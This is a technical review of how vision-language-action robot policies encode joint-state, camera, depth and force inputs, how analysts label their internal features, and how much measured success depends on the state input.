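# Joint-state, multi-camera, depth and force inputs in vision-language-action models: how they are encoded, how their features are labelled, and how far policies rely on them

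## What does a robot policy take in besides images and words?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put away the dishes" and, in most current designs, readings from the robot's own sensors, and it outputs a short stretch of movement. Roboticists call any such mapping from observations to actions a policy. Unlike older policies, a VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web images and text to caption pictures and answer questions about them. Developers then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. Demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, so developers hope that much of what the policy would otherwise have to learn from them, such as what a mug looks like, will carry over from the web training.

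Web data covers only part of what a robot measures. A robot arm reports the angle of each joint and often has a camera on its hand, and some arms also supply depth images or force readings. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that robots produce more complex observations than vision-language models are trained for, such as multiple camera views and body readings. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the robot's reading of its own body the "least examined and least understood input" of these models. It is hard to tell how much a policy relies on such inputs, and harder to tell what the network computes from them, because most methods for labelling a network's internal features were developed for words and photographs.

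### How a VLA turns an observation into movement

π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, shows the usual anatomy. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, built it to tidy kitchens and bedrooms with a wheeled robot. The robot has two six-joint arms with a gripper on each, a torso lift, and four cameras: one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist.

The pretrained vision-language network inside a VLA is called its backbone. In π0.5 the backbone is PaliGemma, whose language part has about two billion parameters. Like other transformers, it processes a sequence of vectors, and each position in the sequence is called a token. A vision encoder cuts each camera image into square patches and computes a vector for each patch. Software splits the instruction into words and pieces of words, then looks up a vector for each one in a table of learned vectors, the embedding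 table. In π0.5, the robot's own readings are rounded to whole numbers and added to the prompt as numerals, so they become tokens in the same way as the instruction. In each of the backbone's 18 layers, attention mixes information across the positions, and the layer produces a new vector at every token. This vector is called the activation, and most analysis of these models starts from it.

The backbone first generates a subtask in plain text, such as "pick up the plate". The action expert, a smaller transformer with 300 million parameters, then generates the motion, drawing on the backbone's vectors through attention. Information flows only from the backbone to the expert, so a change inside the expert can affect the backbone only by moving the robot and changing the next observations. Physical Intelligence added the expert after a first round of robot training and started it from random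 weights. The expert uses flow matching, which turns random noise into motor targets in ten small steps along learned directions.

Those targets form an action chunk, the short sequence of future actions that a policy outputs at once. A π0.5 chunk has 50 steps, or one second of movement at 50 commands a second. Each step has 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers, torso and base. A simple controller drives the motors towards each target in turn, with no separate planner or collision check.

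The policy is trained by imitation on demonstrations, each of which supplies the observation o (all the images plus the body readings), the instruction ℓ and the actions a that followed. Training adjusts the weights to raise log π(a | o, ℓ), the log-probability that the policy assigns to the recorded actions. This objective does not specify which inputs the policy should use to predict those actions. If the wrist image and the joint angles both reveal where the gripper is, the policy can use either, and the training loss alone will not show which one it depends on.

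### What the added sensors deliver

| Input | Typical size at one moment | Units before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Proprioceptive state, fixed arm | 8 numbers | radians for joint angles, plus a gripper opening |
| Proprioceptive state, arm on a mobile base | 16 numbers | metres for positions, unitless numbers for orientations |
| Wrist camera | one or two colour images, for example 256 × 256 pixels | pixel brightness |
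| Depth map | one number per pixel | metres or millimetres |
| Force-torque reading | 6 numbers | newtons and newton-metres |

Proprioceptive state, or simply the state, is the robot's measurements of its own body. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says these can include the position, velocity and torque of each joint, the position and orientation of the end-effector (the hand or tool at the end of the arm), and the gripper's opening and applied force. Few policies receive all of these. The common 8-number state has one number for the gripper and seven joint angles, one for each joint of an arm such as the Franka that *DROID* (2024) uses to collect data.

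The 16-number version comes from a simulated kitchen robot. Zhao and colleagues list three numbers for the hand's position relative to the base and four for its orientation as a quaternion, a standard way of writing a rotation. Another seven give the base's position and orientation in the room, and the last two give the positions of the gripper's fingers. Zhao and colleagues warn that the word "proprioceptive" can mislead here, because the base pose tells the policy where the robot is standing in the kitchen, which is information about the world as well as the body.

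Before these quantities reach the network, software usually scales each one to a common range and joins them into a single list, as *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training these models, does. The numbers in the list have no units, and only their order distinguishes a shoulder from an elbow. The state is still closer to the policy's output than any other input is, because the policy's next commands are also joint angles and hand poses.

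Cameras are either scene cameras, which watch the workspace from a fixed point, or wrist cameras, which are mounted on the hand. When the arm moves, the gripper stays almost still in the wrist camera's view while the surroundings appear to move. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) gives its policies two outside views and one wrist view. π0.5 uses all four of its cameras to choose a subtask but drops the backward-facing one when it generates the motion.

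A depth map has the layout of an image, but each pixel holds a distance from the camera instead of a colour. *FMB* (2024), a dataset of assembly tasks, contains both colour and depth images from four cameras, two on the wrist and two beside the workspace. Software can use the camera's geometry to convert a depth map into a point cloud, a set of positions in space. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Physical AI* that such a cloud is incomplete because it lacks the surfaces hidden from the camera.

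Force readings provide information that cameras miss. Gao and colleagues observe that an image can show an object's shape but leave uncertain its mass, its friction and even whether the hand is touching it. A six-axis reading consists of three forces and three torques at the wrist. These values can be estimated without a dedicated sensor. The Franka arm in *FMB* estimates them with a computational model of the arm, so errors in that model become errors in the readings. Touch pads on the fingers are another option, though the strength of a touch signal does not translate directly into a force.

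Joint encoders, cameras and touch sensors also run at different rates, with different noise and delay, so whoever builds the policy has to align their readings into one observation. A single 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 numbers, while the robot's state has only 8 or 16. But an input's size is a poor guide to its influence, since a few precise numbers may predict the next action better than a whole image.

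### How much of each input the backbone already knows

An input has a pretrained semantic basis to the extent that, before any robot training, the network already ties that input's vectors to concepts a person could name. Zhao and colleagues write that vision and language have had large-scale pretraining, while the robot's state has had none. That is right as a summary, but inputs differ in how much of this basis they have, and the way a designer feeds an input into the network can increase or reduce it.

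After the instruction itself, scene images are the input that most resembles the data used in pretraining. The vision encoders in VLAs commonly come from models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions in web-scale collections, so a picture of a mug on a counter is similar to images in their training data.

A wrist image passes through the same encoder with the same weights, so it inherits the same categories. The viewpoint is unfamiliar, though, because few photographs on the web are taken looking down between two gripper fingers at an object that fills half the frame. Pretraining also offers little help in recognizing that three pictures show one scene at the same instant from different places. The categories therefore still have a basis in pretraining, but a less secure one, and experiments are needed to show how well they apply.

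Driess and colleagues distinguish three ways to encode the robot's state. One of them, text state, writes each rounded value as a numeral. They describe it as the closest of the three to what the backbone might have seen in pretraining, since it is a sequence of numbers in ordinary text. With 256 levels per quantity, a joint near the middle of its range becomes roughly "128". Pretraining gives the network many associations for that string, such as being larger than 127 or appearing in prices and file sizes, but none with the position of a joint. Text state has one structural advantage for an analyst, which is that its tokens pass through the same embedding table as language and need no new weights.

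Special-token state gives each rounded value its own vocabulary entry, while continuous state multiplies the raw numbers by a learned matrix to produce a vector. Driess and colleagues class both as completely new inputs, whose embeddings or projections start from random weights. Neither has any initial connection to words. Even a random projection maps two nearby joint angles to nearby vectors, but the special tokens for neighbouring values start with unrelated vectors, so the model has to learn their order from robot data.

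Force readings, like continuous state, can enter through a new projection that has to be trained from scratch. For depth, a designer can either train a new encoder from scratch or render the depth map as a picture and pass it through the pretrained image encoder, although the picture will look unlike an ordinary image.

Some inputs bypass the pretrained backbone. In MolmoBot, the policy that *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) analyzes, the backbone receives images and the instruction, and the robot's state goes only to the action expert. The backbone can therefore infer the arm's position only from the images.

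All of this describes the model before robot training. That training changes the weights, and a joint-angle vector that was initially noise to the backbone can become closely linked to the instruction and the images. The network can therefore have orderly structure for that input even without a semantic basis for it, but that structure has no ready-made names.

### Why names from language models do not carry over

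Analysts describe the inside of a network in terms of features, which are directions in activation space that they propose each represent one quantity or concept. Naming a direction is a separate task from finding it, and there are two established ways to name directions in language models.

One way to label a direction is to look at the words it promotes. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) showed that part of each layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, and that an analyst can score each vector against every word in the model's vocabulary. If "slow", "slower" and "gently" score highest, the analyst can label the vector "slow". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to VLAs and counted a vector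 as interpretable when at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern.

The other way to interpret a feature is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this as a standard method, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) automates the descriptions because there are too many features for people to describe by hand.

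A joint-angle vector has no vocabulary entry, and there is no particular reason to expect the direction along which a learned projection writes the elbow angle to line up with the direction of any word. Scoring it against the vocabulary would still return a top 30, as it does for any vector with the right number of dimensions, and a determined reader could find a pattern in the list. The calculation does not apply directly inside π0.5's action expert, because the vectors there have half as many dimensions as the backbone's and the final layer produces motion values instead of words.

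The second method works little better. The inputs that most excite a feature of the state are rows of eight or sixteen decimals, with no text to summarise. Analysts can instead replay the video from those moments. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on VLAs that named features by having a person inspect the episodes in which they were active. But a feature might track any of several things visible in the same clip, such as the hand being low, the gripper being open, the bowl being close or the episode having just begun.

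Unlike language data, robot logs contain exact numerical values for joint angles, gripper width and, in simulation, contacts and object positions. An analyst can therefore compare a feature with measurements instead of with words.

### Tools and test beds

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that an analyst fits to predict a known quantity y from an activation a, in the form ŷ = Wa + b. If it predicts well on episodes not used to fit it, the activation contains the quantity in an easily extracted form. The policy may still not use the quantity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe can succeed by detecting something merely correlated with its target, and that later layers may ignore the information it finds.

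A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to find features without labels. It approximates each activation x as a sum of learned directions, x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ, where almost all the strengths αᵢ are zero for any one activation. It is trained to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps few directions active. The method addresses superposition, in which a network represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several of them. An SAE has enough directions to give each quantity its own.

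Clamping holds a feature at a fixed value while the policy runs. If a feature is named "arm going down next", clamping it at a high value should send the arm down, and clamping randomly chosen features equally strongly should not. Ahmed and colleagues set the value as a multiple of the largest strength the feature reached while they fitted the SAE.

Ablation means removing an input or a component and measuring what changes. Removing the wrist camera before training shows whether a policy can learn the task without it, while removing it after training shows how much the policy depends on it. The two results can differ widely, and Zhao and colleagues base their claims about designs only on separately trained policies.

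Either kind of test can run in closed loop, where the policy's actions change what it observes next, or in open loop, where an analyst compares the policy's outputs with recorded data. Small errors can build up only in closed loop.

Much of the evidence comes from two simulators and one collection of real recordings. *LIBERO* (2023) is a simulated benchmark with four suites of manipulation tasks, three of 10 tasks each and one of 100. RoboCasa365, from Nasiriany and colleagues, simulates 365 household tasks, from opening a drawer to packing two identical lunches, and supplies 2,500 kitchen scenes for training. DROID is a dataset of real demonstrations that 13 institutions recorded on a common robot platform. *Pixel Motion Diffusion is What We Need for Robot Control* (2025) reports that DROID contains 76,000 trajectories and more than 350 hours of recordings, across 564 scenes and 86 tasks.

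## How is a joint state turned into tokens?

The backbone of π0.5 represents each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers, whereas a robot's state is a short list of readings. Driess and colleagues compare three ways of encoding the readings as tokens: text state, special-token state and continuous state. The choice determines how many tokens the state takes up, how small a movement the policy can register, and how much of the backbone's language training applies to those tokens.

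### Putting every reading on one scale

Whichever encoding a designer picks, software normalises the readings first, because a joint may turn through several radians while a gripper opens by a few centimetres. If lo and hi are the ends of one joint's range, a reading x becomes

q = 2(x − lo)/(hi − lo) − 1,

which lies between −1 and 1. Take an elbow joint that comes third in the list, has a range of −2.9 to 2.9 radians and currently stands at 0.70. Its normalised value is 0.241.

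The ends of the range often come from recorded data. For π0.5's actions, Black and colleagues set them at the 1st and 99th percentiles of each quantity in each dataset. A copy of Physical Intelligence's code on Hugging Face is written for state values in the same −1 to 1 range. Using percentiles prevents a single faulty reading from stretching the scale and crowding the ordinary readings together. But the physical meaning of a normalised value then depends on the dataset. In a dataset where the elbow only moved between 0 and 1.5 radians, 0.241 would stand for 0.93 radians.

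### Three encodings of one elbow angle

Text state starts by rounding. With 256 bins counted from 0, the bin number is

b = ⌊256 × (q + 1)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The elbow's 0.241 gives 158.9, so the reading falls in bin 158. Each bin is 5.8/256 radians wide, about 0.023 radians or 1.3 degrees, and every angle from 0.680 to 0.702 radians produces the same 158. (Driess and colleagues count from 1, which would make it 159. The code on Hugging Face counts from 0.)

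The code then writes the bin numbers after the instruction, as in "Task: pick up the bowl, State: 131 97 158 ...; Action:". The tokenizer of Gemma, PaliGemma's language model, gives each digit its own token, so the elbow's 158 becomes "1", "5" and "8", plus a space before the next number. Driess and colleagues give an upper limit of ⌊log₁₀ n + 2⌋ tokens per number for n bins. With 256 bins, that is 4 tokens per number, or up to 64 for 16 numbers. Zhao and colleagues count roughly 66 for their kitchen robot, whose state has 16 numbers, and the label and punctuation around the list could account for the difference.

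The released code has no lower clip, so a reading above the range becomes 255 but a reading below it becomes the numeral "-1". The code also cuts overlong prompts from the end. Since the state comes after the instruction, a long instruction can cause joint readings to be cut, with only a logged warning. The default limit is 48 tokens, which is too few for a 16-number state even without an instruction.

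Special-token state uses the same bins but represents each reading with a single token instead of digits. The reading's bin b selects one vector, h = E[b], from a table E with one entry per bin, so 16 readings take 16 tokens. If all joints share one table, its 256 bins and 2,048 values per vector add 256 × 2,048, or about 524,000, weights.

*Think Proprioceptively* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a hybrid called ThinkProprio, which uses one token per number but adds no new vectors. It clips each normalised reading to between −3 and 3, sorts it into one of 256 bins and assigns bin b to vocabulary entry V − 1 − b, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Bin 158, for example, reuses the pretrained vector of the 159th entry from the end. Wang and colleagues call these entries "vocabulary aliases", since they did not stand for joint angles in pretraining. The backbone receives vectors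 of a kind it already processes, but whether neighbouring bins start out with similar vectors depends on which entries are at that end of the vocabulary. Using 32 bins instead of 256 reduced success on one LIBERO suite from 98.4% to 94.5%, while using 512 brought no gain.

Continuous state does no rounding. It multiplies the whole list by a learned matrix W and adds a constant vector c:

h = Wq + c = c + q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + q₁₆w₁₆.

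Each reading is multiplied by its own column of the matrix, so the elbow contributes 0.241 × w₃. The result is a single token for all 16 readings. The matrix and constant add about 35,000 weights. In principle, all 16 numbers can be recovered exactly from the 2,048 coordinates of h, unless some columns are linear combinations of others.

| | Text state | Special-token state | Continuous state |
|---|---|---|---|
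| Elbow at 0.70 rad | "1", "5", "8" and a space | entry 158 of a table | 0.241 × w₃, added to the other readings |
| Tokens for 16 numbers | about 66 | 16 | 1 |
| Smallest step | 0.023 rad | 0.023 rad | no rounding |
| Weights before robot training | pretrained embedding table | new random entries | new random matrix |

The encodings also differ in how the input changes when a joint moves. If the elbow moves from 0.70 to 0.69 radians, the text still reads "158", while the projected vector shifts by about 0.003 × w₃. In the text, a turn of about 1.3 degrees from bin 199 to bin 200 changes all three digits, while a turn of about 130 degrees from bin 100 to bin 200 changes only one. The network therefore has to infer the distance between two angles from the digits, whereas a projection encodes that distance directly in the vector.

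Many policies use more than a single matrix to encode the state. Zhao and colleagues pass it through two learned layers with a smooth nonlinear function, Swish, between them. For a state padded to 32 numbers and a 2,048-wide backbone, the first layer has about 68,000 weights and the second about 4.2 million, which together make the 4.26 million they report. An analyst can read the elbow's starting direction from column w₃ of a single matrix, but with two layers and a nonlinearity, the direction in which an elbow movement shifts the token can depend on where the other joints are.

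The number of tokens per state matters more when a policy receives past states as well as the current one. *MEM* (2026), which adds memory to Physical Intelligence's π0.6, gives this as the reason for replacing that model's text state with a linear projection. MEM trains with six observations spaced one second apart, which would take about 400 tokens at 66 per text state but take six with the projection. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's next model kept the projection, with one token for each past state. Computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues estimate that text state adds about 282 billion arithmetic operations to each call of the policy, against 4.3 billion for one projected token in the backbone.

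### Fitting several robots into one network

A projection matrix has a fixed number of columns, but robots have different numbers of joints. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of π0.5, solves this by padding every state with zeros to 18 slots. That is enough for the largest robot in its data, which has two six-joint arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso lift. A single UR5e arm fills seven of the slots, and a single Franka arm fills eight.

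Those zeros are ambiguous, because a zero in the state also represents a joint at the middle of its range. By contrast, when a robot lacks a third camera, π0 masks the empty image slot so that the network ignores it. The ambiguity is mild in a linear projection, because a zero adds nothing to the vector and that robot's data don't train the matching column. In text, the padding would take many tokens. Each padded zero would be written as "128" and take four tokens, so 32 slots would need about 128 tokens. Zhao and colleagues' count of 66 tokens suggests that their text version omits the padding that their projector receives.

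Padding can also leave the same slot with different meanings on different robots. If software lists an arm's joints first and its gripper last, slot seven holds the gripper value for a UR5e but the last joint value for a Franka. Column w₇ is then applied to both, and the network has to infer which robot it is controlling from the images or the pattern of zeros.

A designer can avoid this with embodiment-specific projectors, which give each type of robot r its own matrix, h = W_r q + c_r. The matrices can have different numbers of columns as long as they all produce vectors of the same width, and no slot has to represent different quantities on different robots. However, each matrix is trained only on its own robot's data, and a new robot starts with an untrained one. The direction for an elbow on one robot also need not resemble the direction for an elbow on another, so an analyst may have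 to find it separately for each robot.

### Where the state enters

Encoding and entry point are separate choices. Zhao and colleagues built five versions of π0.5 that differ in how the state reaches the policy.

One design puts the state in the text prompt, as π0.5 does. Another projects the state to a token and adds it to the backbone's input after the images and the instruction. In both, image and instruction tokens can attend to the state inside the backbone, so by the middle layers the activation at an image patch may contain joint information that came from the state and not from the pixels.

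The third version, used in π0, sends the projected token to the action expert, just ahead of the noisy actions that the expert refines. Black and colleagues give the expert every type of input that was absent from PaliGemma's pretraining, and they arrange attention in three blocks: images and instruction first, then the state, then the noisy actions. No block can attend to a later one, so for a given set of images and a given instruction, the joint angles don't affect the backbone's activations. Black and colleagues chose this order to keep the backbone's input close to its pretraining data. Giving the state its own block also saves time, since the network can process the state once and reuse the result in all ten steps of action generation.

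Because of this difference, if a probe recovers the elbow angle from π0's backbone, the information must have come from the images and instruction. In π0.5, it could also have come from the numerals in the prompt.

The other two versions are much larger. A separate state expert processes the readings in its own stack of transformer layers and exchanges information with the action expert, at a cost of 199 million extra parameters, against about one million for the action-input version. Feature modulation adds 124 million and makes no ordinary token at all. Each layer of the action expert consults the state S and adjusts its own activation z:

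z′ = (1 + γ) ⊙ z + β.

The network computes the scale γ and the shift β from z and S, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. The state here scales and shifts features that the expert has already computed.

| Entry point | Models |
|---|---|
| Text prompt | π0.5, π0.6 |
| Backbone input, as projected vectors | π0.7, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA |
| Backbone input, as vocabulary aliases | ThinkProprio |
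| Action expert's input | π0, MolmoBot |
| Separate state expert | a test version of π0.5 |
| Feature modulation | FLOWER, a test version of π0.5 |

The table places OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of the open-source model OpenVLA, according to Zhao and colleagues, and SmolVLA and FLOWER according to Wang and colleagues. It leaves out GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, because the two surveys disagree about it. Zhao and colleagues report that it feeds a state embedding directly to the action head, the part that generates movement, while Wang and colleagues report that it projects the state into the backbone's feature space. This difference determines whether the backbone can contain joint readings at all, so anyone analysing GR00T N1 should check the code of the version they are using. Wang and colleagues also list π0's state encoder as a multilayer network, but π0's own description specifies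 a single linear projection.

ThinkProprio uses the state a second time, before the backbone runs. Each image patch attends to the state tokens, and the result forms a query that selects one patch to keep. A parallel step does the same with the instruction. The backbone receives only the patches selected at least once, along with a summary of the whole image. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of chained tasks, about 12 of 100 patches are kept. On average, 8.6 are selected using the instruction and 3.5 using the state, with almost no overlap. The patches selected using the state tend to lie around the gripper and the place where it touches an object. Because the joint readings partly determine which patches reach the backbone, blanking out the state in an experiment also changes the visual input.

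### What numerals inherit from language

The backbone has already seen numerals in pretraining. The most likely benefit is that it knows their order and magnitude, since it has probably learned that 158 is a little more than 157 and much more than 12. Robot training would then only have to connect that knowledge to a joint's position, instead of teaching the backbone the order of 256 unrelated symbols.

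The comparison between text and special tokens nearly tests this, because both use the same bins and carry the same information. Driess and colleagues found that special tokens did worse on a table-clearing task, as expected if the argument is correct. But decimal notation helps even a network with no pretraining, because every number is built from the same ten digits and bins 150 to 159 all share their first two. Text state also gives the network about four times as many tokens. A cleaner test would train a second policy with the numerals shuffled, so that bin 158 was always written as "23" and bin 159 as "201". This would remove the order while keeping the notation and token count nearly the same.

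Token values don't need to inherit their order from language. Driess and colleagues report that their method also works well with continuous state, which inherits nothing from language. A projection keeps readings in order because a larger reading always moves the vector further along the same column of the projection matrix.

For some readings, a sense of magnitude could even mislead a network. A quaternion describes the same rotation if all four of its numbers change sign. On a −1 to 1 scale, the orientation (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is written as "192 192 192 192", but with its signs reversed it becomes "64 64 64 64". Nothing in ordinary text would teach a network that these two strings are equivalent. Software can prevent the problem by following a fixed sign convention, which is as necessary for a projection as for text.

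Pretraining also cannot teach the network which joint a reading belongs to. Only its place in the list marks the third number as the elbow, and the network has to learn that convention from robot data. Text makes this harder because numbers below 100 take fewer digits. The elbow's tokens shift along the prompt whenever an earlier joint's reading crosses 100, so the network has to count spaces to find the third number. In a projection, the elbow's reading always multiplies column w₃. Pretraining may therefore help the backbone interpret the size of a reading written as a numeral, but a projection makes it easier to track which joint the reading belongs to.

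## Which way of feeding in the state works best?

No single design works best. Zhao and colleagues compared their five versions of π0.5 under matched conditions and found that the best design depended on the kind of task. Including the current state helped by only one to three percentage points on average. A short history of past states could help more, but mainly when it went to the action expert. Other studies disagree about whether a projected state belongs in the backbone.

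### How the comparison worked

Published VLAs usually differ in backbone, training data and action format as well as in how they take in the state, so comparing their scores shows little about the effect of the state input. Zhao and colleagues compared five versions of a model that differed only in how the 16-number state reached the network, and a sixth that received no state. They started all six from the same pretrained π0.5 checkpoint and fine-tuned all of its weights on the same RoboCasa365 tasks.

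They sorted 45 short tasks into three families before seeing any results: 15 that rearrange objects, 15 that involve hinged or sliding parts such as drawers, and 15 that operate knobs and switches. Each design had a separate policy for each family and made 50 attempts per task, or 2,250 in all, from the same starting scenes as the other designs. Another 20 composite tasks each chain two or three such steps. For these, each design had one policy trained on all 20 tasks, which made 25 attempts at each. An attempt succeeded only if the robot completed every step.

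This set-up favours the text prompt in one respect, because π0.5 had already been trained to use the state as numerals before the experiment began, whereas the other four designs add new weights that were trained only during fine-tuning.

### Results with the current state only

The first four columns of figures are success rates. The last two are estimates of the extra arithmetic each design needs, in billions of operations.

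| Design | Rearranging | Hinged and sliding parts | Knobs and switches | Average | Extra per training example | Extra per policy call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state | 61.7% | 62.7% | 39.5% | 54.6% | none | none |
| Text prompt | 68.7% | 64.3% | 40.3% | 57.7% | 1,114 | 282 |
| Backbone input | 63.2% | 68.8% | 38.3% | 56.8% | 16.9 | 4.3 |
| Action expert's input | 61.7% | 65.9% | 39.6% | 55.7% | 3.5 | 7.6 |
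| Separate state expert | 61.6% | 68.5% | 42.8% | 57.6% | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Feature modulation | 64.3% | 68.2% | 40.3% | 57.6% | 45.4 | 114 |

The text-prompt design scored highest on average, 3.1 points above the policy with no state. To check how much this gain depended on the choice of tasks, Zhao and colleagues bootstrapped over the 45 tasks and got a 95% interval of 0.2 to 6.1 points. The intervals for the other four designs included zero.

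This is moderate evidence that the current state helps. The interval is the only one of the five that excludes zero, and its lower end is close to zero. The result is not evidence that text works better than the state expert or feature modulation, which came within 0.1 points of text despite training on slightly fewer examples. The interval also doesn't account for variation between training runs. Most of the study's comparisons rest on a single run, and a second run with a different random seed could change the ranking.

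The ranking also changes with the type of task. The text prompt was the best design for rearranging objects, where it gained 7.0 points, but on hinged and sliding parts it gained only 1.6, while the backbone input gained 6.1. The state expert did best on knobs and switches, where the backbone input did slightly worse than no state. Rearrangement accounts for about three quarters of the text prompt's average gain, so a benchmark with a different mix of tasks could easily have produced a different winner.

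On knobs and switches, text scored 40.3% and the unrounded backbone input scored 38.3%. Text rounds away small movements, which might be expected to hurt it most on these tasks because they need precision, but the scores don't show this. The comparison can't settle whether rounding matters, because each score is based on 750 attempts, few enough for chance alone to produce a two-point gap.

Some of the benefit may also come from the base pose, which could help a policy locate the counter. That should matter most in rearrangement, where the hand and the base travel furthest. But all five designs received the same state values, so the base pose cannot by itself explain why text gained so much more in rearrangement than the others. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison without the base pose.

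Feeding in the state as text needs by far the most arithmetic, but the numerals lengthen the backbone's input by only about 8%, because the images and the instruction already take up 784 tokens. The extra arithmetic may not slow the robot either. The implementation pads every prompt to a fixed length, and the text version trained and ran at close to the speed of the version without state.

In training, feeding the state into the action expert takes less compute than feeding it into the backbone. At run time it takes more, because the backbone runs once per call, while the action expert repeats its work in each of its ten steps. The state expert takes the least compute of all, although its extra weights take up memory.

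### Adding past states

A single reading gives the arm's position but not its direction or speed. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the four projected designs with windows of 1 to 96 recent states on a subset of the short tasks. Short windows improved performance, but long ones eventually reduced it. Performance fell most steeply on knobs and switches, especially when the history entered through the backbone. They chose eight states for later tests as a practical setting, not an optimum for every task.

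Eight states made the largest difference on the composite tasks, where the policy with no state succeeded 28.4% of the time.

| Design | Form of the state | One state | Eight states | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action expert's input | hand pose | 28.2% | 39.0% | +10.8 |
| Backbone input | hand pose | 34.4% | 33.8% | −0.6 |
| Separate state expert | hand pose | 25.8% | 28.0% | +2.2 |
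| Feature modulation | hand pose | 27.8% | 32.2% | +4.4 |
| Action expert's input | joint angles | 31.4% | 36.2% | +4.8 |
| Backbone input | joint angles | 33.6% | 35.8% | +2.2 |

Eight states occupy eight token positions instead of one, and the extra positions might help on their own by giving the network more room for intermediate calculations. To check this, Zhao and colleagues filled all eight positions with copies of the current state. That version succeeded 30.8% of the time, so the extra positions account for roughly 2.6 of the 10.8 points and the past readings for the other 8.2. The interval for the 8.2-point difference excludes zero.

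The control rules out extra tokens and computation as the main cause of the gain. It can't show which part of the history matters, because copying the current state removes both the past values and their order. The policy might be using the hand's speed or just its position a moment earlier. Feeding the policy the same eight states in shuffled order would help distinguish these possibilities.

In the composite task PrepareToast, the robot places two items and then goes back to close a cabinet. The state history seems to help mainly with closing the cabinet. Over 50 matched episodes, the one-state policy placed both items 64% of the time and the eight-state policy 68%, but the one-state policy went on to close the cabinet in 30% of all episodes, against 56% for the eight-state policy.

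Zhao and colleagues also replaced the eight-state policy's history with copies of the current state, without moving the robot. This changed the proposed action about five times as much at the boundary between two stages as within a stage, probably because the same arm position can occur just before and just after the robot lets go of an item, and the recent movement distinguishes the two. They do not claim that this sensitivity caused the extra successes.

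From these results they suggest giving a single state to the backbone and a short history to the action expert. The evidence for giving the backbone a single state comes from the composite tasks, since the leading designs are too close to separate on the short tasks. The evidence for giving the action expert a history is weaker than the 39.0% figure suggests, because with joint angles the two entry points nearly tie at eight states (36.2% against 35.8%). In every test, however, the action expert's input gains more from history than the backbone's does, including on the 45 short tasks (3.9 points against 0.6).

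By contrast, Physical Intelligence's *MEM*, which runs on real robots, sends its history of states to the backbone along with past camera images. It doesn't test the state history separately, so its results neither confirm nor refute the rule. A known danger of histories is that a policy can learn to continue its own recent motion instead of responding to the scene. *MEM* reports good performance without any special training against this, and suggests that large and varied training data may be the reason. If so, the harm that long histories did in the RoboCasa365 tests could be partly due to the smaller fine-tuning sets.

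### What changes inside when the state is switched off

Zhao and colleagues also tested the finished policies to trace how the state affects an action. They ran each policy twice on 180 moments from demonstrations, four per short task, once with the true state and once with the state switched off. They kept the images, the instruction and the starting noise the same. For projected states, they set the state vector to zero to switch it off.

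The first measurement concerns attention inside the backbone. Each instruction token divides its attention among the image patches, and the test measures what share moves to different patches when the state is switched off. If p and p′ are the two distributions over patches, the share is

½ Σ |pᵢ − p′ᵢ|.

Giving the backbone one state moved 17.3% of the attention over the last six layers, and giving it eight moved 22.0%. The vectors at the image patches changed by 19.6% and 26.2% of their length, respectively. When the state went only to the action expert, nothing in the backbone changed, as the design guarantees.

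The second measurement is of the state's effect on the action. The actions with and without the state are a_on and a_off, and the demonstrated action is a*. The state's correction is c = a_on − a_off, and the correction needed is r = a* − a_off. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between c and r, which is 1 if the state moves the action straight towards the demonstrated one and 0 if it moves the action at right angles to that direction. The relative size is ‖c‖/‖r‖.

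| Design | Alignment | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone input, one state | 0.245 | 0.297 |
| Action expert's input, one state | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| Action expert's input, eight states | 0.270 | 0.382 |

These figures follow the same pattern as the success rates. Feeding one state to the action expert barely moves the action towards the demonstration, while feeding it eight states works about as well as feeding one to the backbone.

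All three corrections are nevertheless modest. A correction with alignment k and relative size m leaves a fraction √(1 − 2mk + m²) of the original distance to the demonstrated action. With the average values, this fraction is about 0.97 for one state in the backbone and for eight in the action expert, and 1.00 for one state in the action expert. So the state typically brings the action about 3% closer to the demonstration in the first two cases and no closer in the third. But a demonstration shows only one of many good ways to move, so an action can improve without getting closer to it.

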